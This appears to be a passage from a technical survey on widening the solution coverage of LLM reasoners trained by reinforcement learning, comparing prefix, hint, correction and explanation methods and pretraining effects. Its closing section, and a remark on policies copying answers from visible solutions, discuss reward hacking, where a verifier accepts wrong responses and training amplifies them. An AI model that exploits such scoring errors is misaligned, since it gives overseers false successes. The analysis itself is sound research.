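The simplified BREAD in the proof starts the student at the expert's next-to-last position and saves the first path that reaches the goal. It then moves the start back by one expert position, finds a path to the saved one, and joins the two. If the expert makes 500 jumps of two places, 12 rollouts from each starting position, or 6,000 in total, are enough to complete the whole path with probability above 99%.

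(The paper's lemma on the failure of ordinary training lacks a "1 −" in its stated probability, but the proof and a later remark make the intended meaning clear.)

The proof relies on position 400 being the same place whether the student walked there or started there. This doesn't hold for text, because a language model's next token depends on everything in its context. The policy may therefore be unable to produce a continuation it learned after an expert's prefix once that prefix is removed. The simplified algorithm also only replays the path it saved, whereas a real policy has to learn something that works on other questions.

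### What BREAD gained

Zhang and colleagues compared BREAD with plain GRPO and with SFT followed by GRPO, using two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. NuminaMath-CoT is a collection of competition problems that is harder than MATH.

| Model and dataset | GRPO | SFT on all solutions, then GRPO | SFT on the solutions BREAD used, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 70.6 | 78.8 |
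| 3B, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| 1.5B, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 36.1 |
| 3B, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5 | 53.7 | 50.2 | 64.7 |

The main gain is in the last row, where BREAD beat GRPO by 17 points and reached the best accuracy of SFT followed by GRPO in a quarter of the training steps. On MATH, BREAD only matched SFT on all the solutions, but it used expert help on just 19% of the questions (37% on NuminaMath-CoT). With the smaller model, BREAD was almost no better than GRPO on NuminaMath-CoT. Adding the whole expert solution as an extra rollout, much as in LUFFY but without its shaping, helped the 3B model less than BREAD did.

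Zhang and colleagues also selected 500 questions that the 3B model failed in three attempts after fine-tuning, trained on 400 of them and tested on the other 100. BREAD's accuracy rose steadily, while the other methods barely improved. Zhang and colleagues describe these questions as unsolvable by the usual combination of SFT and reinforcement learning. That claim is too strong, because a model that solves a question 20% of the time fails all three attempts about half the time. The experiment shows that BREAD learns faster from difficult questions, but it provides little evidence about solutions that the model would miss in hundreds of samples.

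### Whether the skill survives without the prefix

In BREAD's tests, a model trained with 40% of each solution visible also improved on questions with no hint. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of transfer in *POPE*, using a much stricter definition of a hard problem. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has a success rate close to zero on these problems even with up to 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

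The first experiments used no outside help. Plain reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the hard problems. An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty did not make more of them solvable, and entropy exploded. Raising the upper clipping limit had much the same result, and optimising pass@k directly did worse than ordinary training.

Mixing in easier problems didn't help either. The policy improved quickly on the easy problems, then stalled on the hard ones at a lower level than when it trained on those alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of on-policy updates to keep improving the policy on problems where it already earns reward. A related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, but still slowed progress on the hard problem.

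Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) instead adds a short, fixed prefix of a human-written solution to each hard problem, with an instruction to build on it. The policy trains on both the guided and the original versions. As in BREAD, it never trains on the human text itself. This raised pass@8 on the hard problems by about 13% compared with the mixtures of hard and easier problems.

Qu and colleagues give two reasons why the skill carries over to unguided attempts. A model that follows instructions well can build on a prefix it could never have written. It also tends to backtrack and revise earlier steps, including those in the prefix, so its guided rollouts pass through states that can also arise without guidance. When an unguided attempt reaches one of these states, the policy has already learned how to continue from it.

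Partial transfer can be enough. In the ten-step example, suppose that guided training raises the probability of each of the last eight steps to 0.9, and that this gain carries over fully to the original problem. The first two steps are still at 0.2 each, but the policy now solves the problem 0.2² × 0.9⁸, or 1.7%, of the time. About 13% of groups of eight then contain a success, so ordinary GRPO can improve the policy from there if the original problem is in the training mixture. But if the first step requires a one-in-a-million idea, the policy would still almost never solve the problem, even with perfect transfer on every later step. A guided rollout may restate the idea, but the update then reinforces it only in contexts where the prefix has already revealed it.

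On a set of hard training problems, POPE solved 10% more than standard reinforcement learning, measured by pass@16. Its best scores on two contests, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, were 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model. A six-point gain at pass@16 is about two questions on a 30-question contest, so the results on the hard training problems are better evidence of wider coverage than the contest scores.

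Prefixes can also come from earlier computation (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs) instead of experts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) introduces PrefixRL, which has the current policy complete prefixes of successful responses from earlier sampling or training runs. A longer prefix makes the problem easier, so the trainer can adjust the difficulty by changing the prefix length. The paper proves that the PrefixRL objective is consistent with the standard reinforcement learning objective and that PrefixRL needs fewer samples.

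On hard problems, PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as SFT on the same responses followed by reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used to collect the responses. Its final reward was three times as high. The gains carried over to held-out benchmarks, and the method still worked when the prefixes came from a different model family. The policy therefore doesn't need prefixes in its own style, but some model must already have solved the problem at least once.

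### Correcting the policy as it writes

A prefix comes before the policy's own work, so it can't address mistakes the policy makes later. Minimal Intervention Reinforcement Learning (*MInTRL*; Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides help after a mistake, and has a second model check the response while the policy is writing it.

For mathematics, the policy writes 512 tokens and pauses while the judge, usually Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, checks them for errors. If there is an error, the judge deletes everything from the earliest incorrect step on, writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and returns control to the policy. The judge runs at most four times, so it checks only about the first 2,000 tokens of a response that can run to 16,384. In one example, the policy stated that two equations contradicted each other. The judge replaced this with a remark about the apparent contradiction, and the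 policy then derived by itself that the equations only had to hold modulo the number of trees in a circle.

Each prompt gets eight corrected rollouts and eight ordinary ones. The corrected ones mix two authors, which would normally require importance ratios, so Chen and colleagues use a different objective. It comes from the same ideal-policy formula as DPO, with the current policy π_t as the reference:

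$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = r(y) - V$$

This holds for any response y, regardless of who wrote it. Training therefore treats it as a regression problem and minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \hat A(y)\right)^2, \qquad \hat A(y) = r(y) - \bar r_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where the last term is the average reward of the eight ordinary rollouts. If all of those fail and a corrected rollout succeeds, the corrected one has an advantage of 1 and the failures have 0.

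At the start of an update, π_θ equals π_t and the gradient is proportional to the advantage times the gradient of log π_θ(y). This is SFT weighted by the advantage, so it has the largest effect on the least likely tokens in a successful correction. LUFFY's shaped update hardly changes the probabilities of these tokens. The bias towards imitation is the same as with whole expert solutions, but it affects far fewer unfamiliar tokens.

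The MInTRL-Const variant replaces log π_t with a constant for the judge's tokens (−0.2 in mathematics, equivalent to a probability of 0.82). Chen and colleagues describe this as relaxing the pull towards the current policy. As written, the formula also adds an upward push to the probability of every response with an unfamiliar correction, including failed responses. For a 64-token correction whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1, that push is about 13% as strong as the push from a successful response with an advantage of 1.

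### MInTRL's baselines and coverage

The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and three coding benchmarks. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model supplies a target for each token of the policy's own responses. MENTOR is an earlier method that mixes an expert's next-token probabilities into selected parts of a rollout.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics / code | Qwen3-4B, mathematics / code |
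|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.4 / 40.4 | 14.8 / 52.5 |
| GRPO | 17.7 / 47.0 | 52.7 / 65.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 21.8 / 47.8 | 40.5 / 58.8 |
| SFT on the judge's solutions, then GRPO | 25.2 / 59.9 | 51.8 / 70.8 |
| MENTOR | 26.0 / 50.8 | 55.4 / 71.8 |
| MInTRL, original anchor | 29.6 / 55.6 | 51.2 / 71.9 |
| MInTRL-Const | 35.5 / 62.0 | 55.7 / 72.6 |

On the smaller model, MInTRL-Const has a large lead in mathematics, where it also beat GRPO when both had the same training time. On the larger model, it leads MENTOR by less than a point in both domains, though it took less than half the time during the phase with interventions. The judge scored 43.1 in mathematics, well below what the larger model reached with plain GRPO, so the judge could help that model less.

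Chen and colleagues measured coverage using pass@k, with up to 32 samples. Both versions of MInTRL trained on the smaller model scored higher than GRPO at every k, in mathematics and in code. This is evidence of better coverage than GRPO's, but 32 samples are too few to show that the solutions were new to the base model.

In their theory, N corrections can reveal a solution up to (1/ν)^N times less likely under the policy, where ν is the lowest probability the policy gives to any needed token. With ν = 0.01, four corrections could reach a solution 100 million times less likely. However, N counts corrected tokens, and a single intervention can contain 64 of them, which makes the bound so large that it rules out almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the judge always supplies the best next token, but the real judge sometimes replaced correct work with a mistake.

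Performance was best when the judge wrote about 2% to 4% of the tokens. When the judge wrote much more than that, performance fell below that of a run with the same objective and no interventions. A stronger judge didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 8 points higher than the usual judge in mathematics, but switching to it lowered MInTRL-Const's average for both models in both domains. Its corrections may have been less likely under the policy and so harder to learn from.

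Interventions stopped after 200 of the 500 updates, by which time the corrected rollouts had lost most of their advantage over the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues also had a Qwen3-4B-Instruct model judge its own work with access to a private solution plan. With this setup, the original version of MInTRL averaged 52.3% in mathematics, compared with 47.3% for GRPO, so a separate teacher is unnecessary if the trainer can give the model such a plan.

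### Hints that disappear before the update

MInTRL trains on responses that include the outside text. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses outside text only to obtain a better response, then trains the policy to write that response without that text.

In the first pass through the training data, the policy gets no hints. In later passes, it answers each question without help and then, if the question has a hint, tries again with the hint in view. The hint is the opening of a reference solution divided into N parts. After each pass, the method reveals one more part if no rollout was correct, and removes one if at least one was. If p is the unaided success rate and the policy makes K unaided attempts, the expected change in the number of parts is

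$$2(1-p)^K - 1$$

With four attempts, this turns negative once p exceeds about 16%, so hints tend to fade as the policy improves.

A reward gate then admits a guided response to training only if its reward is higher than that of every unaided response to the same question. When rewards are 0 or 1, the guided response must have succeeded where all the unaided attempts failed, and GRPO can't learn from those attempts because they all received the same reward. RGPO adds an SFT loss on the accepted response, conditioned on the original question alone, so a rare idea that the policy used under guidance becomes more likely without it. BREAD and POPE don't reinforce the idea on the original question alone.

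If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and once in ten with one, four attempts of each kind have a 35% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 0.8% for eight attempts without a hint.

Phan and colleagues built an artificial test to separate the effects. Each problem requires a short series of decisions. On easy problems the initial policy mostly chooses correctly, while hard problems contain four decisions on which it has no preference. There are eight types of hard decision, which recur across problems, and the reference solution is always wrong about three of them. After three passes, the results on new problems without hints were:

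| Training method | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning plus SFT on the flawed reference | 12.8% |
| Full solution visible throughout training | 1%, the level of chance |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

GRPO reached 99.1% on the easy problems, so it failed on the hard ones because it lacked successes to learn from. When the full solution was visible, the policy learned to copy the final answer from it, which did not help once the solution was removed.

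The 12.8% arises because a policy that copies the reference can solve only the hard problems that avoid all three flawed types, about 15% of them if the four decisions are drawn independently. Without its reward gate, RGPO did about as well as training on the reference, because the policy also learned from incorrect guided responses. With the gate, RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. These were enough because each decision the policy learned from them applied to many other problems, and it could presumably discover the remaining decisions by ordinary sampling. Real mathematics problems share difficult steps much less regularly.

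The copying problem also appeared in a real model that reads images as well as text. When it was always shown the complete solution, it earned high rewards by giving very short answers, but did poorly on validation questions without hints. RGPO reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because its schedule can eventually reveal the whole reference solution, including the answer. A verifier that checks only the answer would accept a copied answer even if the reasoning was faulty. With three passes, as in the language-model experiments, the stated rule gives only two hint levels, half the solution and all of it.

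Those experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and single-attempt accuracy:

| Method | Four mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| LUFFY | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| BREAD | 20.6 | 28.8 |
| HINT, an earlier method with heuristic hints | 21.8 | 29.9 |
| RGPO | 26.8 | 32.2 |

BREAD's lead over GRPO is less than a point here, compared with 17 points in its own most favourable test. RGPO's result is strong, but most of its lead over HINT comes from MATH-500 and Minerva, and the two differ by only 0.2 points on AIME. None of these scores measures coverage.

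### Explanations written from the answer

Many datasets contain answers but no worked solutions. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the policy the question and the correct answer, asks it to explain how to get there, and uses the explanation as a positive example. An earlier method, STaR, did something similar with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The GRPO version of ExPO adds an SFT term to the training objective, which raises the probability of the explanation and answer given the question alone.

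Zhou and colleagues argue that a good positive example is one that the policy is fairly likely to write and that makes the correct answer a* more likely than the policy's usual reasoning does. Expert solutions tend to be too unlikely under the policy, and the policy's failed attempts tend not to make a* more likely. Explanations written with the correct answer given were much more likely under the policy than expert solutions were, and they usually contained more correct steps than unaided attempts, as graded by GPT-4o.

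They also prove that such explanations lead to the right answer more often on average. Let X be the probability that a chain of reasoning c leads to a*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(c\mid q,a^*) = \frac{\pi(c\mid q)\,X}{\mathbb{E}[X]}$$

so the average of X over the explanations is E[X²]/E[X], which is never less than E[X]. If 1% of chains lead to the answer with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.001, an ordinary chain succeeds about 1% of the time and an explanation 81% of the time.

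A policy that followed this rule would sample from its own distribution over chains that reach the answer, without having to search for them. Ideal RLVR converges to the same distribution as the KL penalty goes to zero. But a real model that sees the answer in its prompt writes something that looks like an explanation instead of applying Bayes' rule. On a hard problem, this may be a weak argument followed by the correct number.

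The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the MATH test set, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The table shows the two hardest levels.

| Model and number of attempts | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 128 attempts | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with SFT on expert solutions, 4 attempts | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with ExPO, 4 attempts | 76% | 23% |

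Taken at face value, this is some of the best evidence in the field for an increase in coverage. Of the 1,324 level-5 problems, the trained model solves more than twice as many in four attempts as the base model does in 128. With that many problems, chance can't explain the difference.

However, the base model's scores look far too low. Weighted by the number of problems at each level, they imply that the model solves about 56% of the test set in 128 attempts. In their BREAD experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured 62.4% for the same model on MATH in a single attempt. A tight length limit or a grader that rejected many of the base model's answers could explain the gap. If so, ExPO's model may have partly learned to finish its answers or present them properly, and the true gain in coverage could be much smaller.

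The comparison with expert solutions is more reliable because both methods used the same training and test conditions. In a separate set of eight comparisons using DPO, the model's own explanations beat expert solutions seven times. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on MATH with regularly refreshed explanations, where expert solutions scored 53.6% and the model's explanations scored 50.2%.

### How far the data lie from the policy

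These methods all train on text that is closer to the policy's own output than a complete expert solution is. Some keep the expert's text in the prompt, so the policy conditions on it but isn't trained to produce it. Others include a few outside tokens in the response, or train the policy on text it generated with help, after removing that help from the prompt.

| Method | What the update reinforces | Help missing at test time | Outside material |
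|---|---|---|---|
| MInTRL | The policy's text with 2% to 4% from the judge, at the best setting | The judge's corrections | A capable judge, or a private plan for the model to judge itself |
| RGPO | The policy's own guided response, without the hint | Part or all of a solution | Reference solutions in any format |
| ExPO | The policy's own explanation, without the answer in the prompt | The final answer | Correct answers only |
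| BREAD | The policy's continuation after a prefix | A prefix of adjustable length | Full expert solutions, for the questions it fails |
| POPE | The policy's continuation after a prefix, and its unaided attempts | A short, fixed prefix | The beginning of a human solution |
| PrefixRL | The policy's continuation after a prefix | A prefix of adjustable length | An earlier success by any model |

BREAD, POPE and PrefixRL have the most stable updates, because every token they reinforce comes from the current policy in the context where it trains. However, the policy may not learn to produce the rare step without help from the prompt. MInTRL, RGPO and ExPO can teach that step directly by raising its probability in a context without the help, but their data no longer exactly matches the policy. RGPO and ExPO also risk teaching the policy to reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't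 support it.

On a problem that nobody has solved, what material is available matters more than how far it is from the model's distribution. There is no solution to take a prefix or hint from, and usually no known answer to explain. MInTRL could still work if a verifier can check a finished solution, as unit tests do for a program, because its judge only has to identify mistakes and suggest a better next step.

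## Covering data supplied before reinforcement learning

Researchers can add expert solutions, prefixes and hints during a reinforcement learning run, but it is simpler to train the model on outside data first and then run ordinary on-policy training. The outside data only have to make correct responses common enough for the policy to sample them.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same questions

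Wu and colleagues compared their DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had reduced coverage on most benchmarks, with SFT of the same model. Both runs used DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher with one attempt per question (40.81% against 36.03%), but the SFT model overtook it at 16 attempts and led by 66.91% to 55.15% at 256.

| Benchmark | Solved in 256 attempts, base / SFT / DAPO | Questions gained / lost by SFT | Questions gained / lost by DAPO |
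|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.4 / 99.0 / 95.2 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 63.2 / 66.9 / 55.2 | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 / 81.8 / 72.9 | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 / 63.3 / 56.7 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 100 / 100 / 92.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |

Across these five benchmarks, SFT gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On AIME 2024, however, the DAPO model solved one more question than the SFT model. Chance could explain SFT's 28 gains and 18 losses on Minerva, but it is unlikely to explain the 49 gains and 25 losses on OlympiadBench or the 15 gains and 2 losses on MATH500.

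SFT and reinforcement learning treat alternative solutions differently. Suppose a teacher solves a kind of problem by one method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and both are always correct. A policy that uses the second method only 0.1% of the time earns full reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't push it to use that method more. SFT does, because this policy's loss is 0.37 higher per solution than that of a policy with the teacher's proportions. If the second method is the only one that works on some other problem, keeping it preserves coverage of that problem.

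DAPO and SFT started from the same model and trained on the same questions, but DAPO used only the final answers, whereas SFT used complete solutions. The base model couldn't have supplied solutions to questions it practically never solves, so any new method in those solutions must come from whoever wrote them. The result therefore shows how much good solutions help, but not that SFT would widen coverage if the model had to write its own training data.

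Yue and colleagues made a similar comparison with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, a process called distillation. Its pass@k curve lay well above the base model's throughout, whereas the curve of Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, fell below the base model's at large k. This comparison is less controlled than Wu and colleagues' experiment because different teams trained the two models on different data. The distilled model also learned to write long responses, so each of its attempts probably takes more computation.

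Distillation also changes what "beyond the base model" means. The ProRL runs started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and some solutions that model could produce may have been far beyond the pretrained model it was built from.

### Global and local coverage

How much a dataset must cover depends on the training that uses it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked this out for training from preferences. In their main setting, the reference model π_ref writes the responses that annotators compare. Global coverage means that no policy gives any response more than C_glo times the probability that the reference model does:

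$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

Local coverage asks for the same kind of limit, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. (The coverage coefficient in the theory of exploration concerned only the best response.)

Purely offline methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, need the global condition. Suppose the reference model writes response A half the time and response B the other half, never writes C, and annotators like A and B equally. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy has changed the probability of A relative to B. A policy with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% for A, B and C therefore has the same loss as one with 50%, 50% and 0%. This is true even if C is gibberish, because no comparison in the data includes C.

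Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the policy's implied rewards for A and B are accurate in absolute terms to within a small error. With an error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the policy can still put 9.5% of its probability on C. Since the reference model never writes C, the KL penalty is infinite, and so is the shortfall from the ideal policy.

A softmax never gives C a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty in a real model is finite. If the reference probability of C is 10^{−40}, the same leak adds a KL penalty of about 0.85, which is still large for rewards between 0 and 1. But C_glo would then be at least 10^{40}. The guarantee for DPO bounds the shortfall by a constant times C_glo√ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error, so the bound would be too loose to be useful. No realistic set of comparisons covers language well enough to keep C_glo small.

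DPO often works anyway because models generalise. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and each starts with a probability of one third. The data contain only the first two. If annotators prefer the second, a linear softmax model shifts weight from the first feature to the second. Shifting one unit of weight gives the responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data become less likely, including the preferred one, while the unseen third response becomes more likely. This is the right outcome if the features reflect quality. Without such shared structure, the probability can go to a bad response just as easily.

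Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, meaning that the data must cover policies close to the reference model. It fits a reward model to the same comparisons, then samples from the policy and penalises its measured KL divergence from the reference model, with weight β. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's divergence can't exceed 2R′/β, so its performance shortfall depends on how well the data cover policies within that distance.

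Local coverage can still be hard to satisfy. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. A policy within that limit can put all its probability on a response that the reference model generates once in 485 million samples, so the local constant can be 485 million. With β = 1, the same calculation gives once in seven samples.

The online samples in this theory carry no new human labels. They help by showing where the policy has gone, so that the penalty can keep it within the region the data cover. This makes training safer but gives the learner no information about good responses outside that region. The learner can reach those only if someone adds them to the data or moves the reference model towards them, for example by fine-tuning it first.

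### Offline comparisons with online samples

Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds an explicit penalty to DPO for diverging from the reference model. Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored comparisons, then samples fresh responses from the current policy to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. The update reduces the DPO loss plus λ times this divergence. HyPO has to generate new responses, but it doesn't need a reward model or labels for them.

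The experiments compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing online posts, using three random seeds. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 42.2% to 46.4% and reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69.0 to 49.0. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

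HyPO's benefit for reasoning was negligible. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.9% on GSM8K before training, 73.6% after DPO and 73.8% after HyPO. None of the tests measured coverage, and the theory gives no reason to expect HyPO to widen it.

### How pretraining data affect later reinforcement learning

Covering data can also enter during pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and trained these with GRPO directly, with SFT, and with SFT followed by GRPO.

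After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in a successful run. With some other random seeds, the model barely improved, even though its training reward looked nearly the same. By 10 billion tokens, this instability had disappeared, and GRPO alone, which used no written solutions, matched SFT followed by GRPO.

On the harder problems of MATH, direct GRPO remained less accurate than SFT followed by GRPO. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, each requiring a new pretraining run. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy before and after GRPO, but did not increase the gain from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining data made that gain much larger, and direct GRPO then matched SFT alone.

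The added text included about 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to problems like those in MATH. The apparently better foundation for reinforcement learning is therefore partly the result of supplying relevant solutions earlier than usual. The experiment also had no run with 10 billion extra tokens of general text, so it doesn't fully separate the effects of the kind of data and the amount.

Sampling more during reinforcement learning didn't have a comparable effect. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues trained on questions that the model had solved at most eight times in 64 attempts. Groups of 5 and 64 rollouts led to similar final scores, but the smaller groups used less computation.

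They also argue that reinforcement learning narrows a model only when SFT comes first. Direct GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After SFT, GRPO raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. However, SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially. After about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the two routes ended with similar pass@32, so they differed mostly in which stage produced the gain.

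The claim also conflicts with Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, in which pretrained models lost coverage without any SFT. However, a test that stops at 32 samples could miss such a loss. Part of Bansal and colleagues' gain may also come from better instruction following, since the pretrained copies couldn't reliably answer questions without eight worked examples in the prompt.

### The smallest useful exposure

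Ordinary pretraining data are too varied for researchers to tell exactly which skills a model has already been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations written as a story, for instance about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of such problems, then applied GRPO. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

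In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length, where the model had little room to improve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems too far beyond the pretraining range gave little or no benefit.

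A second experiment measured how much pretraining exposure reinforcement learning needs. Pretraining included problems of every length up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. GRPO then trained the model on both kinds of story at all lengths. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill didn't carry over to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second kind of story.

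The threshold for success lies between 0.1% and 1% for these models, or between 10 million and 100 million tokens if the shares refer to tokens. The missing skill was also modest, since the models already knew how to carry out long calculations and lacked only the basic relations in a new setting. A new method of proof could require more exposure or a different kind of exposure, and a larger model might need less.

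Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses the same next-token objective on narrower data. They chose problems near the limit of what the model could do. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by GRPO scored 10.8% higher on the hardest problems than GRPO alone. Moving some computation from rollouts to mid-training may therefore improve results.

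### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Training on outside solutions can damage abilities that those solutions don't use. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, whether it used one solution per problem or all of them, while direct GRPO left the score essentially unchanged. *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion.

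The formula for the ideal policy suggests one reason. Among all policies that always answer a question correctly, the closest to the base model is the base model's own distribution restricted to correct responses. Its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly. If p is a quarter, the divergence is about 1.4. A model that reproduced a teacher's 1,000-token solution word for word would have a divergence of about 510 if the base model gave each token a probability of 0.6. Larger changes to shared parameters create more opportunity for forgetting elsewhere, although divergence on the training questions isn't the same as forgetting.

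The size of the difference in Bansal and colleagues' experiment is less certain, because their SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of GRPO (0.00004 against 0.000001), and GRPO also had a small KL penalty. With a lower learning rate, SFT might have caused less forgetting and still taught the model the solutions. Their combined method, which averages a GRPO update and an SFT update at each step, also suggests this. It preserved general abilities about as well as GRPO alone and gave the best pass@32 of any method using one solution per problem, though its pass@1 was lower than that of GRPO or SFT.

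On-policy training can also cause forgetting, as it did on AIME in Wei and colleagues' instruction-trained models. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yuetai Li and colleagues in which models trained with either SFT or reinforcement learning stopped solving some problems they had solved earlier in training. Scores on general benchmarks can stay level while such losses accumulate.

Forgetting was also a drawback of SFT followed by GRPO in the comparison with LUFFY, but that baseline may have been too weak. According to Bansal and colleagues, Limozin and colleagues found in 2026 that several methods for mixing expert data into reinforcement learning had done well in comparisons with poorly performing SFT baselines, and that a correct implementation of SFT followed by reinforcement learning could match or beat them.

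### Style, variety and the teacher

A model that imitates solutions learns their wording as well as their mathematics. Wu and colleagues measured how well ProRL's starting model predicted solutions written by two other models. On AIME 2024 questions that neither the starting model nor ProRL solved, DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude Sonnet 4's had 8.76, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 55% and 11%. Sonnet's text may be harder for any model to predict, but the starting model's familiarity with DeepSeek-R1's style probably explains much of the gap.

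After ProRL's reinforcement learning, the figures rose to 2.20 and 14.91. Solutions to the questions the model still couldn't solve had become even less likely, which is an argument for supplying covering data early. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether those solutions had also become harder for the model to learn.

The number of solutions per problem also matters. Bansal and colleagues' dataset has about 23 per problem, and their main SFT runs used one of them, chosen at random. When they used all of them, SFT alone reached higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either direct GRPO or SFT followed by GRPO, though SFT followed by GRPO had the best pass@1. The larger dataset had both more examples and more varied ones, so either could explain the higher coverage. Few fields have that many good solutions to every problem, and producing them usually takes a strong model or a lot of expert time.

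Agents that act in an environment can also learn from the consequences of their own actions before any reward is available. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents that did this before reinforcement learning outperformed, on three benchmarks, agents that had started from imitation alone. Agents that went straight to reinforcement learning had the worst results and trained unstably. A mathematics problem offers less to learn from in this way, because a wrong line of reasoning usually has no visible consequence until someone checks the answer.

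Training depends less strictly on a teacher when data is supplied before reinforcement learning than when it is supplied during it. LUFFY, which supplies data during reinforcement learning, needs a solution to the same question the policy is failing. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the models saw only two-operation problems in the new setting during pretraining, then learned to solve longer ones through GRPO with rewards for final results. Such data can prepare a model for problems that nobody has solved, provided that people or other models can already write down the individual steps.

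## Reward hacking when the search widens

A wider search also finds wrong responses that the reward function scores as right. Reward hacking requires both a scoring error of this kind and a policy that reaches it. Exploration bonuses and outside data can both make the error easier to reach.

### Which success comes first

Suppose that on each of 10,000 questions, a rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong but accepted by the verifier. With 320 rollouts per question, a training run finds a correct solution on about 3 questions and an accepted wrong one on about 315. If exploration makes both 100 times as likely, those counts rise to about 315 and 9,600. On any one question, the run is still 100 times as likely to find an accepted wrong solution first.

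Training then amplifies whatever the verifier accepted. In a group of 16 with a single success, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +3.87 whether or not it is correct. The ideal policy has the same problem, because it multiplies the probability of every fully rewarded response by the same factor. If it learns to earn the reward every time, it gives the false response 99% of the time.

A correct demonstration can make the correct solution more likely than the false one because it raises the probability of only the correct one. If fine-tuning raises the correct solution to one rollout in 100 and leaves the false one at one in 10,000, 99% of the accepted responses are correct. Most later groups then either provide no learning signal or reinforce the correct solution. But outside data that describe the false solution shift the odds toward it just as easily.

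### Reward models away from their data

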